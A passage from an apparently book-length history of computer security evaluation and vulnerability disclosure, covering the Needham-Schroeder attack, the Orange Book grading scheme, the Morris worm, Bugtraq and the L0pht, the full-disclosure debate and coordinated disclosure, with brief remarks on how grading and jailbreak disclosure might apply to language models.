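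Cryptographers who study the encryption itself can't assume that it is perfect. They use security games, which developed from a definition that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982. In a simple game for public-key encryption, the attacker receives the public key and chooses two messages of equal length. A referee secretly tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two accordingly, and hands over the result. The attacker then guesses which message it was. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

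advantage = |Pr(correct guess) − ½|

The scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can gain more than a negligible advantage.

The definition rules out any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key, see which result matches, and win every time without breaking the cipher. The same method would reveal a real message if the sender had only a few likely ones to choose from, such as "buy" and "sell". A secure scheme therefore has to add randomness to each encryption. Researchers can also make the definition stricter, for example by letting the attacker see decryptions of other ciphertexts. When two papers use the same game, their security claims mean the same thing, and a reader can tell what would refute them.

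### Three messages and a dishonest participant

The protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 shows how much a protocol's security depends on which attacker is assumed. Their protocol, described in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, was meant to let two computers confirm each other's identity over a network that an intruder might control. The public-key version has seven messages, but four only fetch public keys. In the other three, the two computers, called Alice and Bob, each generate a random number to use once. In this example, Alice's number is 4117 and Bob's is 9302, though real ones are much longer.

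1. Alice sends Bob "4117, Alice", encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends Alice "4117, 9302", encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Bob "9302", encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob could have opened the first message, so when 4117 comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. Bob likewise concludes that he is dealing with Alice when 9302 comes back, because only she could have opened the second message. An eavesdropper who records all the messages learns neither number.

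*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that Bob's conclusion can be wrong. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory, a dishonest user of the same network.

| Step | Sender and receiver | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alice to Mallory | 4117, Alice | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | 4117, Alice | Bob |
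| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Mallory intercepts it | 4117, 9302 | Alice |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice, forwarding Bob's message unchanged | 4117, 9302 | Alice |
| 5 | Alice to Mallory | 9302 | Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | 9302 | Bob |

Mallory can't read Bob's message in step 3, so Mallory forwards it to Alice. She decrypts it, finds the 4117 she was expecting and, following the rules, sends 9302 back to Mallory, who she thinks wrote it. Mallory passes 9302 on to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two numbers as proof of identity, Mallory can ask it to move £1,000 out of Alice's account.

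In the repaired protocol, Bob adds his name to the second message, which becomes "Bob, 4117, 9302". When Mallory forwards it, Alice finds Bob's name where she expected Mallory's, and stops. Mallory can't remove the name without decrypting the message.

The attack had gone unnoticed for 17 years, and someone had even published a proof that the protocol was correct. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe then showed how software could find the attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a small system. Lowe gave it one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages and also take part as an ordinary user. FDR found the attack on the original protocol and none on the repaired version. Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on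 this small one. The analysis still assumes perfect encryption.

Needham and Schroeder had already assumed that an intruder could alter, copy and replay any message, which they admitted might seem "an extreme view". They had not considered that the intruder might also be a participant. In his *Keynote Address* (1999), Needham recalled that they had assumed the participants "worked in the way they were supposed to work". Anderson and Bond (Ross Anderson, not the James Anderson of the 1972 report) make a similar point about the shared-key protocol in Needham and Schroeder's paper, which its inventors claimed only would protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

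Lowe's attack can't begin under that assumption, because Alice never starts a conversation with anyone dishonest. The assumption was plausible for a network of colleagues in 1978, but much less so in 1995, when strangers were starting to do business over the internet. The same three messages were insecure once the attacker could be someone Alice chose to talk to.

### When the agreed attacker is the wrong one

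A standard attacker can also become outdated or omit something that real attackers do. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson observe in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (2002) that the standard attacker had become so familiar that people assumed Needham and Schroeder had tried and failed to defend against it. That attacker may learn old session keys, the temporary keys that protect a single conversation, but usually not a key still in use.

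An early version of SSL, the protocol that protects web traffic, broke this rule. It offered strong encryption for domestic use and weak encryption for export, because of the kind of controls Meyer had cited in 1977. Canetti and colleagues describe an intruder who breaks a weak key while the client is still using it. When the client reconnects, the intruder poses as the client and opens a second session with the server, asking for strong encryption but supplying the broken key. The server sends a challenge for the client to sign. The intruder passes it to the real client, which treats it as part of the reconnection and signs it. The server may then grant the intruder privileges it reserves for clients with strong encryption. Later versions of SSL prevented this by making the client sign a summary of all the earlier messages.

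Canetti and colleagues found further attacks that arose when two protocols ran side by side, each of which looked safe when studied alone. Researchers can respond by giving the standard attacker more powers, but this makes the analysis harder and papers less comparable. They also have an incentive to keep the old attacker, since reviewers already accept it and earlier results use it.

The mismatch was larger in deployed systems. At the first CCS conference in 1993, Ross Anderson presented a study of cash machine fraud. Most of the thefts he examined exploited mistakes in how banks built and managed their systems, and very few involved a clever attack on the cryptography.

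## 1978–1999: Government grades for secure systems

After the Air Force stopped funding its secure version of Multics in 1976, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for several smaller attempts to build a security kernel. But as Lipner points out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), the developers were government contractors, not the companies that sold computers. Even if a kernel succeeded, there was no obvious way to get it into a product that ordinary customers could buy.

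Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2004), recalls that custom systems also became harder and more expensive to maintain as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and developers moved on to other work. Ordering one was difficult too. The specification for Autodin II, a secure military network, did not properly define a kernel, which led to a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The Defense Department cancelled the network in 1982.

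Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security work, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Under his new plan, computer companies would put security into their normal products, and a government agency would grade the results for free. Manufacturers disliked this less than the idea of building to government specifications.

### The bargain with Inman

The NSA was the obvious agency to do the grading, but Walker thought its habit of dictating designs and classifying everything would drive companies away. Early in 1980 he began proposing a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, when Walker explained this that August to Inman, the NSA's director, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to stop it. Then he calmed down, offered to support a centre inside the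 NSA, and agreed that it should not work the way the agency's communications security staff did. Walker did not know that Inman had already settled this privately with Walker's boss.

The centre opened in 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center. It lost its independence as the NSA merged its own computer and communications security work in 1985 and absorbed the centre's evaluations by 1990. Housing the centre at the NSA also made it harder to extend the scheme to civilian buyers, because civil libertarians and Congress resisted giving the agency a larger role outside defence.

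### Seven grades

In August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Some of those involved had wanted each developer to choose the requirements for its own product from a menu. Roger Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, argued that procurement officers needed a single scale because they knew how to buy things but not how to compare technical designs. A colleague borrowed the lettering from bond ratings. Within each letter, the numbers ran upwards from 1 so that nobody could later add an easier class below the minimum.

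The main division was between C and B. In a C system, access control was discretionary, meaning the owner of a file decided who could read it. In a B system it was also mandatory, meaning the machine enforced the military's classification levels whatever the owner wanted. If Anna owned a Secret report and Boris had no clearance, she could share it with him on a C system but not on a B system.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reprinted the Orange Book's summary of what each class required. Lipner counted the evaluations the centre completed in each class, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

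| Class | What the system had to do, or its maker had to show | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Nothing (for systems that failed to reach a higher class) | not counted |
| C1 | Keep users' data separate and let users restrict access to it | 1 |
| C2 | Also hold each user accountable, through logins and a record of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Also label data by classification and enforce the labels on a defined set of users and files | 28 |
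| B2 | Also enforce the labels throughout the system, follow a formal security model and deal with covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | Also meet the three conditions for a reference monitor, with no inessential code in the part that enforces security | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design and a proof that it fits the model | 4 |

A buyer who chose A1 over B3 therefore got no extra features, only better evidence that the existing ones worked. But a product could not earn a high grade on evidence alone, because each class also required a fixed list of features. Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, gives the example of KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system that divided one mainframe into several virtual machines. Its structure and proofs were good enough for A1, but it couldn't tell apart the individual users inside each virtual machine, as even C1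 required, so it would have received a D.

### Proving the design but not the code

To earn an A1, a developer had to write an exact mathematical description of what each security operation did and prove that these operations obeyed the security model. A1 required this design proof but not a code proof, which would have shown that the program itself did what the description specified.

Suppose the specification bars Anna's sorting program from writing to the canteen menu while it has the radar report open. A design proof can show that this rule stops the program from copying the report into the menu. But if a programmer leaves the check for this rule out of one routine that writes to files, the report can still leak, even though the proof is still correct.

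The drafters first planned a class, A2, that would require proof of the code, but they dropped it in 1983 because nobody could yet meet it. At least one government customer asked for an A2 product anyway, so that the product would not become obsolete. Verifying code was too slow. Researchers had verified the code of one security program, the Encrypted Packet Interface, which had more than 4,000 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate from that project that a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines a day, and that fewer than 200 such specialists existed. The kernel of SCOMP, Honeywell's secure minicomputer, had about 10,000 lines, and there were another 10,000 lines of trusted software outside it. At the estimated rate, one person would have needed roughly seven to twenty years to verify the kernel alone.

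Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading program for automating proofs, called design proof on its own a "travesty of mathematical proof". They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought design proof was sensible. By the time anyone had proved a whole system, he said, the vendor would be three or four versions further on. He also argued that a code proof was useless if the specification was wrong, so it made sense to look for flaws in the design first.

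Experience partly supported both sides. At the System Development Corporation, programmers changed the design as they worked and finished before the specification writers, who ended up deriving the formal specification from the code. This was close to what Boyer and Moore had feared. On Blacker, a later project to build a set of network security devices, the company made its proof team read the code as well, and the team caught problems early.

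Proof covered only part of what could go wrong. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, reports that the secure core of LOCK, a system built for the NSA to A1 standards, took 211,000 hours of work, or about a hundred person-years. The formal methods found flaws of the kind they targeted. But in a 90-day study of a mail system the team built on top of LOCK, ordinary testers caught far more flaws than the assurance specialists did. That count included flaws of every kind, not just security flaws, so it is better evidence of whether the product worked than of whether it kept secrets.

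### Slow grades and few buyers

Vendors had helped draft the criteria and thought they knew what to expect. An early draft named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, as an example of C2. In 1984 evaluators gave it a C1, the only one they ever awarded. Lipner recalls that RACF missed C2 because it didn't ensure that new files contained no remnants of deleted ones. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, recalls that RACF missed it because customers could switch off the record of security events. In both accounts, IBM had put its customers' wish for speed ahead of a requirement.

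Much of the criteria's wording turned out to be ambiguous, and the people who wrote it often disagreed about what they had meant. Evaluators treated their decisions as a kind of case law, and each new interpretation took weeks, months or sometimes years of review. Schaefer says interpretations always seemed to add requirements, which people called criteria creep. In 1988 a contributor to the online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

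Products could become outdated during this process. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full trials with customers did not start until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. The kernel also lacked support for Ethernet, and export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies. The developers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating, but Lipner, the responsible manager at DEC, cancelled it in 1990 because he did not think sales would cover the cost.

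SCOMP did reach the market, and in 1985 it became the first A1 system. Verifying it took an enormous effort. The tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so people had to do much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 system would have a market at most 5 per cent larger than a B3 system, and the company settled for B3.

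The government had said it wanted such systems, but it did not buy accordingly. Agencies put strong security requirements into their requests for bids and then waived them. When the Air Force tried to insist on B2, a procurement officer refused because only Multics qualified, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other offices demanded A1 when B1 would have been enough, since nearly every user of their machines was allowed to see nearly everything. Schaefer could not even persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use a product from its approved list.

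Part of the reason was that high-grade systems were awkward to use. The Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the Bell–LaPadula rules was almost unusable for military e-mail. Companies had even less use for them. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their data than about disclosure, and they had no equivalent of Secret and Top Secret. With so few buyers, each system had to carry a large share of the development costs, and the high prices put off still more buyers.

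In 1987 the government adopted a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92", and required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This worked, largely because vendors were already submitting their standard operating systems for C2 ratings, so agencies could comply by buying what they would have bought anyway. But a C2 rating did not necessarily apply to computers as people used them. As of 1996, the rating for Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled.

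### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

European governments thought the Orange Book's fixed lists of features were a mistake. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed on their own criteria, known as ITSEC. Under ITSEC, a vendor described what its product was supposed to protect, and commercial laboratories graded how good the evidence was that it did so.

ITSEC, the European scheme, was much more popular than the American one. *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* (Smith, 2000) found 242 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1999 on official American, British and Australian lists. The average rose from about 3 a year in the 1980s to 30 a year from 1994, and most of the growth came from ITSEC. One reason was cost, since a vendor put the price of one American B1 evaluation at $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable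 European one was $1 million. Smith also points out that the British government enforced its rules about buying evaluated products and the American government did not.

The two approaches merged in the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. It has seven levels of assurance, and documents called protection profiles set out the requirements for types of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. Five governments had agreed in 1998 to accept many of each other's evaluations, so vendors no longer had to repeat them in each country. But buyers now had to check which requirements a product had been graded against, as well as its grade. Schaefer thought that even sophisticated customers would struggle to compare so many slightly different profiles. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, summed up Smith's later research by saying that the scheme was bad but better than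 all the others.

More seriously, a product's grade did not seem to predict how it would fare under attack. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding vulnerabilities in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products did no better than the rest. In 2014 the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and began testing only specific features.

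### Two verdicts

Lipner concludes that if the Orange Book was meant to produce a rich supply of highly secure systems, it failed. It also drew researchers and vendors into work on formal models, documents and features that customers never used. He gives it some credit for the lower grades, since most major vendors sought a C2 rating and the features it required are now common, but he thinks vendors might have added those features anyway.

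Schaefer judged the scheme by the systems it certified, and wrote that in 2004 essentially nothing on the market offered protection equal to the B2-rated version of Multics or to GEMSOS, a kernel rated A1. Popular operating systems had millions of lines of highly privileged code and needed constant security patches.

These verdicts are compatible, because a product can be very secure and still not sell. Schaefer's is harder to test because so few high-grade systems went into use. At a 2013 conference, Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and he and some NSA veterans cited a Multics machine at the agency that had run for 20 years without one. Smith, who was on the same panel, had used Multics systems that did receive fixes, and he noted that nobody had shown that the unpatched machine stayed secure.

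### What a grade depends on

A grading scheme needs products that stay the same long enough to evaluate, agreement on the property being graded, and buyers who insist on the grade. The Orange Book defined a clear property to grade, at least for the military, but products kept changing and most buyers did not choose graded products.

Language models do not fully meet any of these conditions. Evaluators could grade a version of a model whose weights the developer has frozen, but developers replace their models often, and the grade would apply only to that version with a particular system prompt, filters and tools, since these also affect what the model does. Agreeing on a property is harder. Bell and LaPadula could state what a computer with military secrets must never do in two short rules, but there is no comparable rule for what a chatbot should refuse. The ordinary software around an agent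 is a better candidate for grading, because a property such as "sends no e-mail without the user's approval" is precise enough to specify and test, and perhaps to prove.

Governments could be the committed buyer by refusing to purchase ungraded systems, as Britain did with security products. The red-teaming specifications that Gekker and colleagues recommend might make evaluators more consistent. But if officials waive the grading requirement whenever a cheaper or newer model is available, developers will have the same reason as Honeywell to settle for a lower grade.

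## 1988–2002: Hackers and full disclosure

In 1988, while the Pentagon's evaluators were grading individual products, a worm spread to thousands of computers overnight. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released this one on the internet on the evening of 2 November. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories.

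GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, described four ways in which the worm got into a machine:

- Sendmail, a program that delivered electronic mail, had a debugging feature that let a distant user send the machine a program to run.
- Fingerd, which gave out users' names and telephone extensions, had an error like the one in the C example earlier, so the worm could overwrite memory by sending too much text.
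- Many users had passwords that a program could guess. In one earlier study, researchers guessed up to 30 per cent of passwords from the account name and a few variations.
- Some computers let in users of other "trusted" computers without a password, so one infected machine gave the worm access to its neighbours.

The worm copied itself so often that it clogged the machines, though it erased nothing. The press reported that it had infected 6,000 computers. Somebody had reached that figure by taking an estimate that 10 per cent of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

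Programmers at Berkeley posted patches within two days. More than a month later, several vendors reportedly still had none. One large vendor told GAO that it would have to prepare and test about 12 versions of each patch and find customers it had no record of, which could cost millions of dollars. Delays by both vendors and users also left a different flaw open. Soon after the worm, intruders used it to enter computers at Mitre and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, although Berkeley had patched it in October. Livermore was still waiting for one vendor's patch. Mitre had installed the patch on many machines, but not on the one the intruders chose.

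Nobody was in charge of the internet, so it was unclear whom to tell about the worm. Many sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news of the fixes. DARPA, as the Pentagon's research agency was now called, decided to set up a Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), a DARPA official agreed the plan with the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute twelve days after the worm appeared, and the agency announced it on 6 December. CERT's coordination centre had five staff and more than a hundred outside specialists on call. It could recommend repairs but not order them.

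### Quiet reports and slow repairs

CERT soon became the usual place to report a vulnerability. Its staff checked each report, told the vendors, and published an advisory once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) explained in *Crypto-Gram* why many researchers came to resent this. Since CERT would not publish before there was a fix, a vendor could keep a vulnerability secret by not fixing it, and some did so for years. Vendors also threatened researchers who wanted to go public, or ran smear campaigns against them. And CERT's advisories were often too vague for administrators to tell whether an attacker could get into their systems.

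Paul Vixie (1994), a programmer who admitted responsibility for the most recent major hole CERT had reported, defended CERT's approach. In his account, attackers usually found a hole and used it until a defender eventually noticed and told CERT. Some vendors then wrote a patch, while others ignored the report. When CERT announced that the hole existed, the remaining attackers learned about it too. Vixie wanted defenders to get the details sooner, but he saw no way to tell only them and thought CERT's approach did the least harm.

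Supporters and opponents of full disclosure largely agreed that attackers often knew about a security hole first and that vendors often did nothing about it. They disagreed about whether the greater danger came from idle vendors or from attackers who had not yet heard of the hole.

### Bugtraq and the conventions

On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for discussing vulnerabilities. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman trace much of the later security profession to this list and the people around it. The first message in its archive was about a recent CERT advisory, and the first reply praised the sender for giving the facts "without a bunch of legal noise". Early subscribers wrote from NASA and Mitre, and from addresses such as crimelab.com. Messages went out unchecked until June 1995, when Chasin began moderating the list because of the amount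 of noise.

The Bugtraq mailing list became the centre of full disclosure, the practice of publishing a vulnerability in detail without waiting for the vendor's fix. Rauch (1999) points out in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that many people on the list did tell the vendor first, and that they posted workarounds more often than exploits. Rauch, whose company ran the list by then, also thought that open discussion taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistake. Rauch wrote that memory overruns like the one in fingerd had once produced ten new exploits a week and now produced only a trickle. This was premature, as attackers were still writing worms that used them in 2001.

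Hackers also had their own conferences. Jeff Moss founded DEF CON in Las Vegas in 1993 and Black Hat, aimed more at companies and government, in 1997. These gave hackers an audience for attacks, as academic conferences had for cryptographers, but with less ceremony. At Black Hat in 1997, a hacker called Hobbit went through a list of problems in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's director of Windows NT architecture interrupted from the audience to say that one point was wrong, was asked to wait for questions, and interrupted again.

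### Tools that anyone could run

Vendors often dismissed written reports of flaws as theoretical. According to Schneier, a vendor could deny that a flaw existed if the researcher described it only vaguely, or say that nobody could exploit it if the researcher gave technical details but no code. Working code was much harder to dismiss, and it let people check whether the patch worked. The L0pht, a Boston hacker group, took "make the theoretical practical" as its slogan.

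Releasing a tool was one way to disclose weaknesses. SATAN, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published in 1995, searched a network for known weaknesses and listed them. The list could help an administrator make repairs or an intruder choose a target. Critics vilified Farmer for releasing it, but by 2001 companies were selling similar programs as ordinary security products.

Windows passwords were a better demonstration because the weakness was in one company's design. Windows NT stored each password as a hash, the result of a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, which copied the hashes into a file. An attacker could then guess a password, hash it, and check whether the result matched a stored hash.

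The L0pht's program, L0phtCrack, automated the guessing. For compatibility, NT had kept an older type of hash that turned every letter into a capital and treated a 14-character password as two separate seven-character passwords. For a 14-letter password, the split reduced the number of possible guesses from 26¹⁴, or more than 60 billion billion, to 2 × 26⁷, or about 16 billion. A member of the group later said that experts had expected cracking an NT password to take thousands of years, but L0phtCrack took days or sometimes hours.

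Microsoft said that pwdump's ability to extract password hashes was "not a security flaw" but a reason to protect administrators' accounts. This was a reasonable response, since pwdump worked only for someone who already had an administrator's privileges, but it did not explain why the hashes were so easy to crack.

In 1998 the Cult of the Dead Cow, an older hacker group that was good at getting publicity, released Back Orifice, which let one person control another's Windows computer remotely. Somebody had to install it on the victim's machine first, so it worked like the Trojan horse in Anna's sorting program. It exposed the weak design of Windows 95 and 98, which let any program do almost anything, more than any particular mistake. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* quotes a "morality alert" in which the group called Microsoft the vendor of a "digital sieve" and proposed to "let the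 public determine which one of us looks better in black".

### From the loft to the Senate

The L0pht began as storage space. In interviews for *'We Got to Be Cool About This'* (Fisher, 2018), the members recall that two of them had filled their homes with second-hand computers, and rented a loft for the equipment and for their wives' hat-making business. At first the members shared exploits among friends, and anyone who brought one to the bar got a free round of drinks. They became known outside hacker circles only when they started publishing what they found.

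Hackers also needed a way to tell employers and journalists which of them to trust. White hats reported vulnerabilities to the vendor, and black hats used them to commit crimes. *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?* (Shaw, 2000) describes a debate about whether groups like the L0pht belonged to a third category, grey hats, who disclosed vulnerabilities to everyone. The labels simplified people's behaviour, since one person might do all three in a year, but they let people say "hacker" without meaning "criminal".

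On 19 May 1998 seven L0pht members testified before a Senate committee, all under their hacker names. Congress had already held hearings on narrower aspects of computer security, according to the National Security Archive (2019), although people often call this one the first on the subject. The chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. Peiter Zatko, who testified as Mudge, replied that any one of them could. CBS News reported that some experts suspected the claim was exaggerated.

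The group's complaints about vendors were easier to check. In the U.S. Senate transcript (*S. Hrg. 105-609*), Zatko said that companies often repaired a flaw only after the L0pht had gone public, because ignoring it was cheaper and nobody could hold them liable. Chris Wysopal, testifying as Weld Pond, said that some vendors had a fix ready but gave it only to customers who complained. He contrasted them with Kryptonite, which would pay up to $1,000 if a thief got past one of its bicycle locks. Zatko began to point out that those locks could be picked too, and six years later cyclists showed that some of them could be opened with a ballpoint pen.

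Zatko also mentioned that his day job was breaking into companies' networks at their request. In this work, called penetration testing, a client pays outsiders to attack its systems and report how they got in. The Air Force's tiger teams had done much the same in the 1970s, and James Anderson's objection to them still applied. But companies wanted to know about the holes that testers did find, and hackers who had published good attacks could point to them as evidence of their skill. In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security firm that advertised the hackers on its staff.

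Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Wearing Many Hats* that hackers earned this standing by publishing openly and handling the press skilfully. They base the history on archives and dozens of interviews, and Adam Shostack, who took part in many of these events, endorses most of it on the Shostack + Friends Blog. But the hackers they describe had good reason to remember their influence as large. Goerzen and Coleman acknowledge that outside events also helped a great deal. The dotcom boom, fears about the year 2000 bug and the attacks of September 2001 all increased demand for security experts, and publication helped determine who got the jobs.

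### The case against "information anarchy"

By 2001 some critics thought that publishing vulnerabilities was doing more harm than vendors' delays in fixing them. One was Scott Culp, who managed the security response centre at Microsoft, a frequent target of the hackers' disclosures. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) named five worms from the previous year, Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, which had together caused billions of dollars of damage. Each used a vulnerability for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some used the same file names and identical code.

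Culp accepted that the flaws were the vendors' mistakes, but said that software this complex would always contain flaws, so researchers had to handle them carefully. He rejected three claims made for full disclosure: that it helped administrators protect their systems, persuaded users to act and put pressure on vendors. He argued that administrators needed a patch or a workaround, and could apply either without knowing how the attack worked. Users had not installed the patches, though some of them had been available for up to a year before the worms struck. And if openness led to attacks on customers, vendors would become less open.

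Culp argued that researchers should tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish which products were affected, how serious the problem was and how to fix it, but not the method of attack. He conceded that skilled criminals would still write worms, but he wanted to make it harder for novices.

Elias Levy, Bugtraq's long-time moderator, had already disputed the best-known example, Code Red, in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (Levy, 2001). He pointed out that Code Red was based on an earlier worm, which exploited a vulnerability that nobody had publicly described. Code Red itself used a more sophisticated method than the one the security company eEye had published. Levy accepted that eEye's announcement had prompted somebody to release the worm, but thought Microsoft's own, less detailed advisory might have had the same effect. This weakens Culp's claim about Code Red, but not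 his claim about the other four worms.

Levy also doubted that researchers and vendors could keep details within a trusted group. Exploits had leaked from smaller groups before, and any fix to open-source software reveals the flaw to anyone who reads the changed code.

Culp had compared publishing vulnerabilities to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that in this case there was a fire. He argued that attackers might have known about a vulnerability for months before an honest researcher rediscovered it, and that secrecy would remove vendors' reason to fix it quickly. He proposed judging secrecy and disclosure by the "window of exposure", the total danger over a vulnerability's life, measured as the area under a graph of danger against time.

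Whether publishing a flaw is safer than keeping it secret depends partly on how quickly users install the patch. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a secret flaw exposes users to 1 unit of danger a week, and the vendor takes 104 weeks to fix it. The total is 104, ignoring the danger that remains after the fix. Publication might raise the danger to 10 units a week but produce a patch in 4 weeks, after which the danger falls to 2 units a week until users have installed the patch. If installation takes 30 weeks, the total is 4 × 10 + 30 × 2 = 100, slightly better than secrecy. If it takes a year, the total is 144, considerably worse.

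Schneier's strongest evidence was that vendors had left flaws unfixed for years until people published them. Culp's was the patch gap, in which users stayed exposed long after vendors had released a fix. Both were probably right about the delay they emphasised. Publicity could embarrass a vendor into writing a patch, but it did much less to get thousands of busy administrators to install it.

Schneier and Culp also disagreed less about practice than their argument suggests. Schneier favoured giving the vendor a few weeks' warning, and agreed with Culp that handing out attack tools anyone could use was irresponsible. In November, Microsoft and five security firms, including @stake, agreed to withhold exploit details for 30 days after first announcing a vulnerability. *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001) names Wysopal, who was by then at @stake, as the plan's chief architect.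 Members could still share the details with each other and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement, so Levy called the group an "information cartel". Later disputes were mostly about how long such delays should last.

### The underground's objection

Some hackers opposed publication for different reasons. Goerzen and Coleman describe the anti-security movement of the early 2000s as technocratic and even aristocratic. Its members thought knowledge of exploits should stay with the underground hackers who had the skill to find them. Bugtraq gave that knowledge to amateurs, known as script kiddies, who could run an exploit without understanding it. Bugtraq also helped a security industry that the movement's members thought had bought off their friends. When argument failed, some began "Project Mayhem", a campaign to break into white hats' computers. They succeeded so often that security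 professionals came to see being hacked as a rite of passage.

The complaint about amateurs was reasonable, and Schneier shared it. Once somebody has written an easy-to-use tool, attackers no longer need skill, and anyone can distribute copies for free. But the movement's remedy would have left the holes open for its own members. Their insistence on keeping exploits to themselves was also good evidence for full disclosure, since it confirmed that skilled attackers had exploits vendors didn't know about.

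### Microsoft changes course

In early 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that security was now the company's "highest priority". Microsoft began to hire people from the community it had been fighting, a policy that a former L0pht member described to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One of those hires was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake. She started BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers to the company.

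The hackers' campaign was one cause of this, but it had been running for about five years. In 1997 an NT marketing director had already said that Microsoft was listening to hackers, and Zatko had left a dinner with its staff convinced that they did not understand the problem. By the end of 2001, though, the worms had cost customers a great deal of money, and the research firm Gartner was advising companies to abandon Microsoft's web server. The threat of losing customers probably mattered more than embarrassment, though years of public demonstrations had taught those customers to blame Microsoft.

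Publishing a flaw put effective pressure on a vendor when the public could identify the vendor, anyone could verify the flaw, and the vendor could fix it. L0phtCrack met all three conditions because the passwords it cracked were in a Microsoft product, administrators could run it on their own passwords, and Microsoft could change how it stored them. Schneier opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, such as air traffic control. People who publish jailbreaks today can name the developer and demonstrate the flaw, but the developer often has no patch that would remove it.

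The L0pht's claim that it could take down the internet in 30 minutes met none of these conditions. The weakness was in old protocols that connected many companies' networks, so there was no single vendor to embarrass, and no one company could replace them. The group also couldn't safely prove the claim in public. The claim made headlines anyway, but two decades later the National Security Archive found that many of the basic questions raised at the hearing still had no good answer.

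## 2000–2025: Deadlines, bounties and legal protection

Between 2000 and 2025 most researchers and vendors settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a vulnerability tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline.

### One report from start to finish

The following case is invented but follows the usual steps. Nadia, a security researcher, discovers that a home router will send part of its memory, sometimes including passwords, to anyone on the internet who sends it a certain request. She is the finder, and the router's manufacturer is the vendor. On 1 March she sends the vendor a description of the flaw and a short program that reproduces it, and says that she will publish on 30 May, 90 days later. Until then the flaw is under embargo, which means that everyone who knows about it keeps it secret.

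If nobody replies, or if a dozen other manufacturers use the same code, Nadia can bring in a coordinator such as CERT. A coordinator has contacts at many companies and can vouch for a finder they have never heard of and get them all to release their patches on the same day.

The flaw also receives a CVE number, such as CVE-2016-7613. Mitre started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in 1999 so that everyone would use the same name for the same flaw. Before that, two security products might list one flaw under different names, and an administrator couldn't easily tell whether a patch covered both entries.

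Next, someone works out a severity score from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable product, the basic score is

score = exploitability + impact

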